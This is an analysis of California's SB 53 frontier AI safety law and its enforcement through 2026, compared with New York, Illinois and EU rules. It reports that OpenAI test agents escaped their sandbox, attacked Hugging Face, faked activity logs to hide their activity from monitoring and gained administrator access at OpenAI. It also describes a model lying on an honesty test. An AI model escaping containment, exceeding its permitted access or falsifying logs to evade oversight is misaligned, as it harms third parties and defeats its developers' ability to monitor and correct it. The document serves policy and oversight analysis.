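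The usual reply is that a violation's other consequences matter more to a company than the fine. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, thinks the fines are too small to justify delaying a release by even a day. He thinks the law's main advantage is that "OpenAI appears to have broken the law" is much easier to explain to people than a dispute about a voluntary policy. A court's finding of a violation could also help the victims of a later accident argue that the company had been careless, and shareholders might sue if the company had assured them that it was complying.

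However, Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that the investors and computing providers who fund billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. The damage to a company's reputation also depends on somebody establishing that a violation took place. A watchdog's accusation is easy to deny, and only the Attorney General can bring the case that would settle it. The reply is therefore much stronger if the Attorney General sues from time to time.

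### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the act took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

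OpenAI wasn't certain that the model could do this. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests, so OpenAI couldn't rule it out. In one test, on simulated computer networks, the model solved 12 of 15 scenarios, up from eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the misalignment safeguards its framework required for a High model, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging research or hiding its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation on 10 February and described the safeguards as necessary before deployment.

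For a model with High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires security controls, safeguards against misuse by customers, and safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". The disputed requirement therefore concerns OpenAI's internal use of the model, and OpenAI could have violated it without selling the model to anyone.

OpenAI seems to have used the model heavily. When it announced the model, the company said the Codex team had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. The framework doesn't define "large-scale", but it would be odd if this use didn't qualify.

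OpenAI also came close to conceding that the safeguards were missing. It monitored its staff's use of Codex, but only asynchronously, so the checks came too late to stop the model from doing something harmful. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for the formal report on internal deployment risks that the framework calls for. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the framework required the safeguards.

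#### What the framework requires

The framework sets out its rules in a table, with the risks of a High model in one column and the safeguards in the next. The safeguards column includes "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", and the only condition is that the internal deployment be large-scale.

OpenAI relies on the risk column. According to that column, a model that can get around OpenAI's technical controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's handling of every other risk. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a serious cyberattack, without a human directing it. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that was High in cybersecurity and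 also had long-range autonomy, and it promised to clarify this in future versions.

On the Midas Project's simpler reading, the framework required the safeguards because the model was High and OpenAI used it widely. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agreed that the passage was unambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him either. He complained that OpenAI had neither admitted breaking its plan nor changed it before the release.

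OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. The passage about autonomy is the only part of the risk column that explains why a model good at hacking should need protection against misalignment, so it is natural to connect that protection to autonomy. The heading of the safeguards column also calls its contents "guidelines".

A second table in the framework could support either side. Its row on long-range autonomy says that if a model is High in any of the main risk categories, OpenAI will "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report". Read literally, this applies to every High model, autonomous or not. But because the row is about autonomy, OpenAI could argue that it applies only to models with that ability. The literal reading would also have covered earlier models that OpenAI rated High for biology, starting with ChatGPT Agent in 2025. OpenAI had therefore either ignored the requirement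 for months or never read it literally.

The critics still have the better argument. The line in the safeguards column begins with "Require" and contains no exception for models without autonomy. Outsiders can only go by the words OpenAI published. If a company could defend itself by citing an intention it revealed after choosing its safeguards, almost no promise would bind it.

#### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

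OpenAI could lose even on its own reading if GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The company told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" this ability, a conclusion it based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a public test of command-line tasks.

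The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the world's best results on tests of completing long tasks alone. OpenAI had treated the model as High for hacking because it couldn't rule that out, and Mowshowitz argued that it should likewise have assumed long-range autonomy until it had a proper test.

The system card's results are mixed. OpenAI saw "improved long-horizon autonomy" in its network tests, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's harder test of multi-stage attacks. The framework's definition is also demanding, because it requires the model to be able to deceive people when an attack calls for it. OpenAI may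 well have been right about the model's abilities, but its evidence was thin.

#### Was the Preparedness Framework legally binding?

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its frontier AI framework, and OpenAI didn't publish the document it now designates as that framework until 28 May. In February, it could have argued that the Preparedness Framework was only a voluntary policy. But the duty to publish a framework began on 1 January, so OpenAI would then have had to point to another published one. If it had none, it would have violated the law by failing to publish a framework (the first item in the penalty clause) instead of by breaking one (the fourth).

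OpenAI doesn't seem to have made this argument. It told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" and defended its interpretation of the wording.

If the Attorney General had sued and won, the penalty would probably have been small. Nolan wrote that OpenAI could face millions of dollars in fines, but that would require a court to find several violations. The clearest violation is a single broken promise, which carries a maximum penalty of $1 million. Nobody had reported any harm from it, and OpenAI had itself disclosed the weakness of its monitoring.

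The Attorney General might have added a claim about misleading statements. Gallagher notes that OpenAI says in the system card's introduction that it was "activating the associated safeguards", but acknowledges the gap much later in the document. The claim looks weak because the same document contains the correction.

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI did violate the act, but was uneasy about the incentives a penalty would create. OpenAI was in trouble because it had made a good commitment and been honest about not meeting it. The same accusation would be much harder to make under OpenAI's vaguer legal framework of May 2026.

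Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, thought a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 asks so little of companies. OpenAI could have lawfully rewritten the disputed line before the release and published its reasons within 30 days.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. It doesn't appear to have taken any public action over GPT-5.3-Codex since.

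### Other alleged violations

Critics renewed the complaint in July 2026, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Several experts argued in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (Nolan, 2026) that the models had reached "Critical", the Preparedness Framework's highest level. A model can qualify as Critical by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

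Johnston thought a plain reading put the models over that line, though he conceded that another part of the definition was vague. The definition requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. Returning to the February dispute, he argued that OpenAI could no longer say the models lacked long-range autonomy, because they had reportedly worked alone for days, and he asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the Critical level and said it was conducting a thorough review.

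This second accusation fits SB 53 less well than the first. By July, OpenAI had designated its separate legal framework, and Nolan's article describes the Preparedness Framework as voluntary. The Attorney General would first have to persuade a court that the promise to halt development was still enforceable under the act.

Gallagher describes a possible violation by Google. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, but later said Google had carried out additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that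 Deep Think had been running on this model all along.

If that is right, users had a new model for seven days before its transparency report came out, which would violate the act if the model was above the compute threshold. If Google told the truth about Gemini 3 Pro, it could still have owed a report for a substantially modified version. Outsiders can't tell which is the case, and Gallagher reports no official finding.

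The other cases are either too old or less developed:

| Company | What happened | Could SB 53 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | In August 2025 it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on a test where its framework allowed less than 50% | No, because the act had not taken effect |
| xAI | In June 2026 it replaced its framework, apparently without publishing a justification | Yes, if the changes were material and no justification exists |
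| Anthropic | In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause | Probably not, because the commitment was in its voluntary policy |

xAI's missing justification may be the easiest of all these cases to prove. The Attorney General wouldn't need to know how the company tests its models or what its staff intended. The old and new frameworks are both public documents, and either xAI published its reasons within 30 days or it didn't.

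### Has anyone paid a penalty?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53, and the Attorney General doesn't appear to have publicly sought one. Investigations can stay confidential, so this doesn't show that the office has ignored these complaints. The office served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September and said it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

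On 16 November, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The state is seeking civil penalties, but the caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, not SB 53.

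## Why did the Hugging Face attack not have to be reported?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to a complaint that the California Department of Justice later filed against OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. The company says it didn't know until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

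Cal OES concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. That is clearly right under three of the law's four definitions of a critical safety incident, because no public account describes a death, an injury or damage close to $1 billion. The fourth definition requires no injury, and it is much less clear whether the attack met it.

### What must a developer report, and how fast?

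Section 22757.13, which AGORA reproduces, requires every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident involving its frontier models to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The report can be very short. Cal OES's form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The act doesn't require the developer to explain what it has done to prevent a repeat. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

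| Kind of incident | Harm required | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury | No: no known injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | No: far too little known harm |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No: no known injury |
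| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably |

The agents carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control, both of which the definition of catastrophic risk describes. But on the natural reading, a catastrophic risk materialises only when the catastrophe happens, so even an attack that did $900 million of damage would not count if it hurt nobody.

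Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, complained at a hearing on 10 August of "gaping holes" in what the state would learn about a serious cyberattack (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). She was slightly too hard on the law, since she applied the 50-casualty and $1 billion tests to any loss of control. One injured person is enough for a loss of control to count as the third kind of incident.

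But that lower bar has the odd effect that whether a developer must report a loss of control to California depends partly on which target the agents happen to pick. If the agents had broken into a hospital's network, and one patient had come to harm because the staff couldn't open her records, OpenAI would have had to report it, even if the agents' behaviour and OpenAI's failure to notice it had been exactly the same as in July.

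The 24-hour deadline has a similar problem, because it applies only once there is already a critical safety incident. Suppose an agent belonging to Alder, the invented company, takes over the controls of a chemical plant, and an explosion looks likely by evening. Nobody is hurt yet, so the loss of control has not "caused" an injury, and on a literal reading the deadline doesn't apply unless the agent also deceived Alder. The Legislature presumably wrote the deadline for this kind of emergency, and a court might well apply it here anyway, because the act requires courts to interpret it liberally. Alder would be reckless not to call the police in any case.

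### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The fourth kind of incident is one in which a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows catastrophic risk has materially increased. Deception during an evaluation meant to provoke it doesn't count.

The best public evidence of deception came in late August, after OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to investigate. They found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Developers use these logs to see what an agent has done, so faking them looks like a way of subverting monitoring. OpenAI could object that the agents were trying to pass a test, not to deceive their developer. The phrase "to subvert" in the act does suggest a purpose, but the act includes no method for establishing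 a model's purpose.

SB 53's exclusion for safety evaluations appears only in the fourth definition, and it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, such as telling a model that it is about to be replaced and watching whether it lies about its work. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. OpenAI could argue that a developer who tells a model to hack, with its usual safeguards reduced, should expect some deception. But expecting deception is different from designing a test to elicit it, and nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted to find out whether the agents would falsify its records.

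The hardest condition to judge is whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told the August hearing that the incident required a combination of three unusual circumstances that did not represent normal deployment, including reduced safeguards and a highly persistent prototype that OpenAI used only internally. He also said OpenAI had found no evidence that the agents reached its own customers' data, or Hugging Face's customer data on a broad scale. If the attack needed a rare combination of circumstances that OpenAI has since removed, it is weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

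This defence has two problems. First, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development and use as well as its deployment, so safeguards on released products don't address a danger that arises in testing. Second, the combination may not be so rare. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though the public doesn't know how serious most of those cases were.

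Still, the faked logs must help demonstrate the increased risk. If they helped hundreds of agents attack another company unnoticed, the condition looks satisfied. If they only hid some cheating on a test, and OpenAI would have missed the attack anyway, the link to catastrophe is much weaker. The act also doesn't specify a baseline for measuring the increase. On the public facts, a court could rule either way, and a cautious company would have filed a report.

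If OpenAI discovered the incident by 21 July, when it announced its models' involvement, such a report would have been due within 15 days, by 5 August at the latest. OpenAI could argue that the 15 days began only when it learned about the deception, because until then it had discovered an attack but not a critical safety incident. That reading would give a company less reason to examine its own logs closely.

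### How did the state reach its answer?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is true but doesn't explain why the fourth definition didn't apply. Mission Local's account of the state's position includes no analysis of the faked logs.

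Snow also testified about two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings, so he may not have known about the logs. The committees' briefing paper for the hearing, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), wouldn't have prompted legislators to ask about deception. It described the reporting duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and left out the definition involving deception, the only one the attack might have met. Cal OES gave its statement to Mission Local after the findings came out and still did not change its position.

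OpenAI didn't take a position at the hearing. Lindsay said he couldn't give a "categorical legal or policy classification" until the company had finished its investigation, and he offered to follow up with the committee. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control," which Lindsay said has both technical and legal meanings. He said OpenAI considers factors such as whether a model was pursuing the objective it was given and whether humans could contain it. Under the first factor, an agent that breaks into another company's servers to find the answers to its assigned test might not count as out of control, a result the Legislature can't have intended.

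In practice, the developer decides first whether an incident is reportable, using evidence that only it has. Cal OES can disagree, but if the developer doesn't report the incident, the agency has to learn of it some other way. Members of the public can also send reports, which Cal OES may review. Cal OES's opinion doesn't bind the Attorney General, who could still sue over a missing report and seek the act's civil penalty. He doesn't appear to have publicly accused OpenAI of failing to file one.

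The act's whistleblower chapter defines one kind of critical safety incident more broadly. It includes unauthorised access to the weights of any foundation model that results in any damage to or loss of property. If thieves copied Alder's best model and sold it to a competitor without hurting anyone, the theft would meet this definition but probably not the one for reports to Cal OES. The broader definition only helps determine which employees the act protects and doesn't create a duty to report. Covered employees are those responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, so a security engineer who guards model weights against theft has a good claim to protection, even though Alder might not have to report the theft to the state.

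### Did OpenAI have other duties under SB 53?

OpenAI must follow its own framework whether or not anyone gets hurt. The company had designated its Frontier Governance Framework six weeks before the attack, so if that document promised a safeguard for agents in testing and OpenAI didn't use it, the company violated the act.

But the framework is vague about internal use and acceptable risk, so a prosecutor would need to find a definite commitment that OpenAI broke. The prosecutor could look at how the framework says OpenAI will identify critical safety incidents, which the act requires it to cover. Hugging Face noticed the attack first, which suggests a weakness in how OpenAI identifies incidents, but OpenAI may still have followed the procedure it described.

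The internal-use duty is harder to apply. It covers only assessments that OpenAI made, and the company may not have made one before the test. Its investigation afterwards very likely included one, at least informally. If OpenAI files every three months, counting from 1 January, an assessment it finished in August would have reached Cal OES around 1 October. So the state could have received a confidential account of the danger this way, though outsiders can't tell whether it did, and the account would have arrived weeks later than an incident report.

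SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. This ban fits the state's later accusations against OpenAI better than the reporting duty does, because the accusations are largely about what OpenAI told the public.

### The investigation and the lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced a formal investigation into the attack by early September, and his office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. In its complaint, the California Department of Justice says OpenAI responded with a small amount of already public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. The department accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knew about.

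If SB 53 had required OpenAI to report each loss of control, Cal OES would already have had at least a basic record of those incidents, and the act would have allowed it to pass the reports to other state agencies.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the press release announcing the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had left the test environment. It also alleges that agents have since attacked other targets, including foreign government databases that hold health information, and in one case gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself.

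The two laws in the complaint's caption, the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance law, don't have SB 53's casualty and damage thresholds. (A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with the public's health, safety or comfort.) Both also allow a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which alone would be a good reason for the state to choose them, since SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money.

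The state could still use a violation of SB 53 to prove an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law, without seeking SB 53's own penalty. The allegation most likely to support this is that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". In the complaint's introduction, which does not mention SB 53, the state uses this allegation mainly to show deception. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, and the state argues that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI didn't follow its policies.

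Whether OpenAI also violated SB 53 therefore depends on which policies the state means. It did if it broke a promise about catastrophic risk in its Frontier Governance Framework. If it broke an unpublished rule about how engineers set up tests, it probably did not, though the breach could still help prove that a public assurance was misleading.

OpenAI says it has published technical reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*. Lindsay had made a similar case to legislators in August, saying that OpenAI had stopped the relevant tests, completely redesigned its testing environment and brought in outside investigators so that it wasn't assessing its own work. He argued that the lesson was "safer testing and stronger defense, not less testing", because developers need to know what a model can do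 before criminals get something similar.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI covered up the attack, but it doesn't address whether the company was careless beforehand. The outside investigation can't settle that either, because METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it responded. OpenAI also limited their investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May.

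Several nonprofits had sued four days before Bonta did. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other groups joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies as well as OpenAI. The groups allege that AI models acting without human control have entered an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to Philadelphia's police, among many other incidents. If those events happened as alleged and injured nobody, SB 53 would require a report only where the model had also deceived its developer as the fourth definition describes.

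### Was the narrower law a mistake?

Senator Scott Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong but that the work wasn't finished. By September he was among those telling Mission Local that it had been a mistake to abandon SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. He said he believed the older bill would have covered the attack.

He is probably right. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including one in which a model acted on its own without a user's request. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had increased, as it could under SB 53's fourth definition. But nobody would have had to show that the agents deceived anyone, and the bill did not exclude evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour.

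It is unclear how much a report would have helped in July, since Hugging Face announced the breach within days. Earlier warnings might have mattered more. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, the same month as the irregular activity. If the law had required OpenAI to report such events, state officials could have asked about its test environment two months before the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, puts more weight on SB 1047's mandatory audits and its duty to prevent this kind of incident.

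Newsom's office rejected the criticism. A spokesperson said that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the Department of Technology's yearly review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so nobody has a standing duty to reconsider it, even though it failed to trigger a report in July.

### Proposals to change SB 53

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it, saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Earlier that month, Lindsay had listed the rules OpenAI supports: published safety frameworks, rigorous risk assessments, evaluations before deployment, secure model weights, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 already covers most of these in some form. OpenAI's proposals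 would mainly add compulsory assessments and evaluations, since the current law mostly requires companies to describe what they do. Supporting reports of "serious" incidents doesn't commit OpenAI to much while "serious" remains undefined.

At the hearing, Anthropic's Kyla Guru raised a different gap, which is that SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with non-frontier models but doesn't require it. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. One of the models involved was not a frontier model, so removing the injury requirement wouldn't have been enough to cover it. Guru suggested that legislators consider lowering the act's compute threshold.

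In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The order led to the November recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow and for more transparency into automated AI research.

No amendment to SB 53 appears to have become law in 2026. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, when it was too late for most new bills. The session ended on 30 November, when any bill that had not passed expired, and the new Legislature first meets on 7 December. In early December, therefore, no bill is pending, and the proposals are only recommendations and requests. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to sign any amendment the Legislature passes.

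The simplest fix would be to delete the words "causing death or bodily injury" from the definition that covers loss of control. But the act doesn't define loss of control, so Cal OES could then receive many reports of minor incidents. OpenAI alone has counted more than 80 cases, and some may have been trivial, such as an agent that ignored an instruction and stopped when someone noticed. Cal OES was due to get two positions for all its work under the act. Companies might also test less or define loss of control narrowly.

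A better rule might require a report within 15 days whenever a model gets into someone else's computer system without permission, whatever the damage. Companies could usually tell whether that had happened, and the rule would have covered Hugging Face, the German website and Anthropic's three cases, provided it applied to all foundation models. Developers could use the summaries they already send Cal OES to list the cases they contained internally. The rule would still depend on a company noticing what its agents had done, and OpenAI says it didn't notice in July.

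### Cal OES's first annual report

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The act doesn't expressly require Cal OES to publish the report. As of early December 2026, no report is due, and none appears to have come out.

Cal OES's first annual report may not arrive on 1 January 2027. The Department of Technology must make its recommendations "on or before" that date, but Cal OES's duty to report only begins then. Cal OES could reasonably argue that it can publish later in 2027.

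The report will probably leave out the Hugging Face attack, because it has to cover critical safety incidents and Cal OES has decided that the attack wasn't one. If no incident qualified during the year, the report could truthfully give the total as zero, even though OpenAI admitted that year to losing control of its agents more than 80 times. Cal OES could avoid misleading readers by adding how many reports it received from developers and the public, and how many it decided did not qualify. The act neither requires nor forbids including those figures.

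If there were only one or two qualifying incidents, a reader could probably guess which company was involved, as with figures on the internal-use summaries. Cal OES may therefore have to leave out the details that legislators would need to judge whether the definitions work.

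## How do federal law, other states and Europe affect these duties?

As of early December 2026, no federal law, executive order or court ruling appears to have removed any duty under SB 53. Companies now have additional obligations because New York and Illinois copied much of the act and the European Union has its own rules for the same kind of model.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed the House 110-0 and the Senate 52-5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Both laws define catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents almost exactly as SB 53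 does (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

The EU's AI Act is binding and places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. A company may decline to sign the Code, but must then show equivalent compliance by other means (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

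| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Companies covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds | Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations; no revenue threshold |
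| What they publish | Framework and transparency reports | Same, but the framework must go into detail | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to address risk |
| What goes to government | Internal-use summaries and incident reports | Same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Same as New York, plus the redacted audit report | The full framework, a report on each model, and incident reports |
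| Audits | None required | None required | Yearly, by an independent third party | No yearly compliance audit; outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

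New York's statute caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the fines as "starting at" that amount. Under Europe's AI Act, a company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

### What would one company have to do differently?

Suppose Alder, the invented company, develops its models in California and sells them in New York, Illinois and Europe.

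From January 2027, Alder can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement must name Alder's contact people and, if Alder is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Alder must renew the statement every two years and help pay for a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois has a similar rule but requires renewal every year.

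Both states will publish lists of the companies that file. California has no register, so these lists will be the first official record of which companies consider themselves large frontier developers. A company that files in New York could hardly deny that SB 53 covers it, because New York's definitions match California's.

New York also requires Alder's framework to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten topics, while SB 53 only requires a description of how it "approaches" them. An answer such as "We apply appropriate safeguards" may be enough for California but looks risky in New York. New York's Department of Financial Services can write regulations to implement the law, so it could eventually specify how much detail is enough.

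New York's rules on internal use are also stricter. California lets Alder choose its own reasonable reporting schedule, but New York's oversight office has to agree to the schedule. That office may also share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. SB 53 doesn't address whether Cal OES may share them.

Starting in 2028, Illinois law also requires Alder to hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules, including the duty to follow its own framework. Neither Alder nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. Alder must let the auditor see unredacted versions of its published documents, but it can insist that the auditor read them on site and take no copies. The auditor must describe any material departures from the rules and assess Alder's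 internal controls. Alder then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

California removed roughly this check from SB 53. New York's legislature had also passed one, but it was removed after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

The Illinois audits could help California enforce its own law. If Alder uses the same framework everywhere and the auditor finds that it skipped a promised test, California's Attorney General can read the finding on Alder's website. But redactions may hide the important part, and under the Illinois text, even that state's own officials can see only a redacted report.

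The incident deadlines differ most visibly. Suppose Alder discovers on 3 May 2027 that an agent has deceived its monitors in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. California's deadline is 18 May, but New York and Illinois require a report by 6 May. The 72-hour period in those two states begins once Alder knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a long internal investigation wouldn't postpone the deadline. Alder might as well send California the same report that day, because it couldn't plausibly deny to Cal OES a critical safety incident it had already reported to New York.

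OpenAI could have argued in New York or Illinois, as in California, that the Hugging Face attack met none of the four definitions, so a shorter deadline would not have settled the dispute. The European Code fits the attack better, because it sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches and doesn't require an injury. But it may not cover a prototype that OpenAI had never put on the European market.

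### Can a single framework serve all four?

Requirements for published safety frameworks are mostly converging. The three states list the same ten topics, and Anthropic and OpenAI both already use one legal framework for California and Europe. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the shared template has "effectively become a national standard", although the agencies, audits and whistleblower rules still differ. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further signs of agreement.

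Alder would have to write to the strictest requirement on each point. New York requires detail. The European Code requires risk tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one that no current model has reached. It also requires an estimate of when Alder's models might pass the highest tier. The Code covers harmful manipulation of people, which isn't among the three kinds of conduct in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. An Illinois auditor will need promises specific enough to check.

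The EU's AI Office receives the full framework, but the public may see only a summary. California, by contrast, requires Alder to publish the framework itself, with redactions only where the act allows them. Alder could therefore write one framework, send the full version to the AI Office and publish a version with the permitted redactions in California.

A shared framework also exposes a developer to penalties in several states for the same failure. If Alder skips a test in 2028 that it promised in all three states, it could owe up to $1 million in each for a first violation, or $3 million in total. California could also enforce a promise about biological weapons that Alder added to satisfy the EU. Alder's lawyers might prefer a separate framework for California with fewer promises, and SB 53 doesn't clearly forbid that. But if New York required the fuller one, both documents would be public,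 and Alder would have to explain why it promised Californians less.

### OpenAI's request and the equivalence clause

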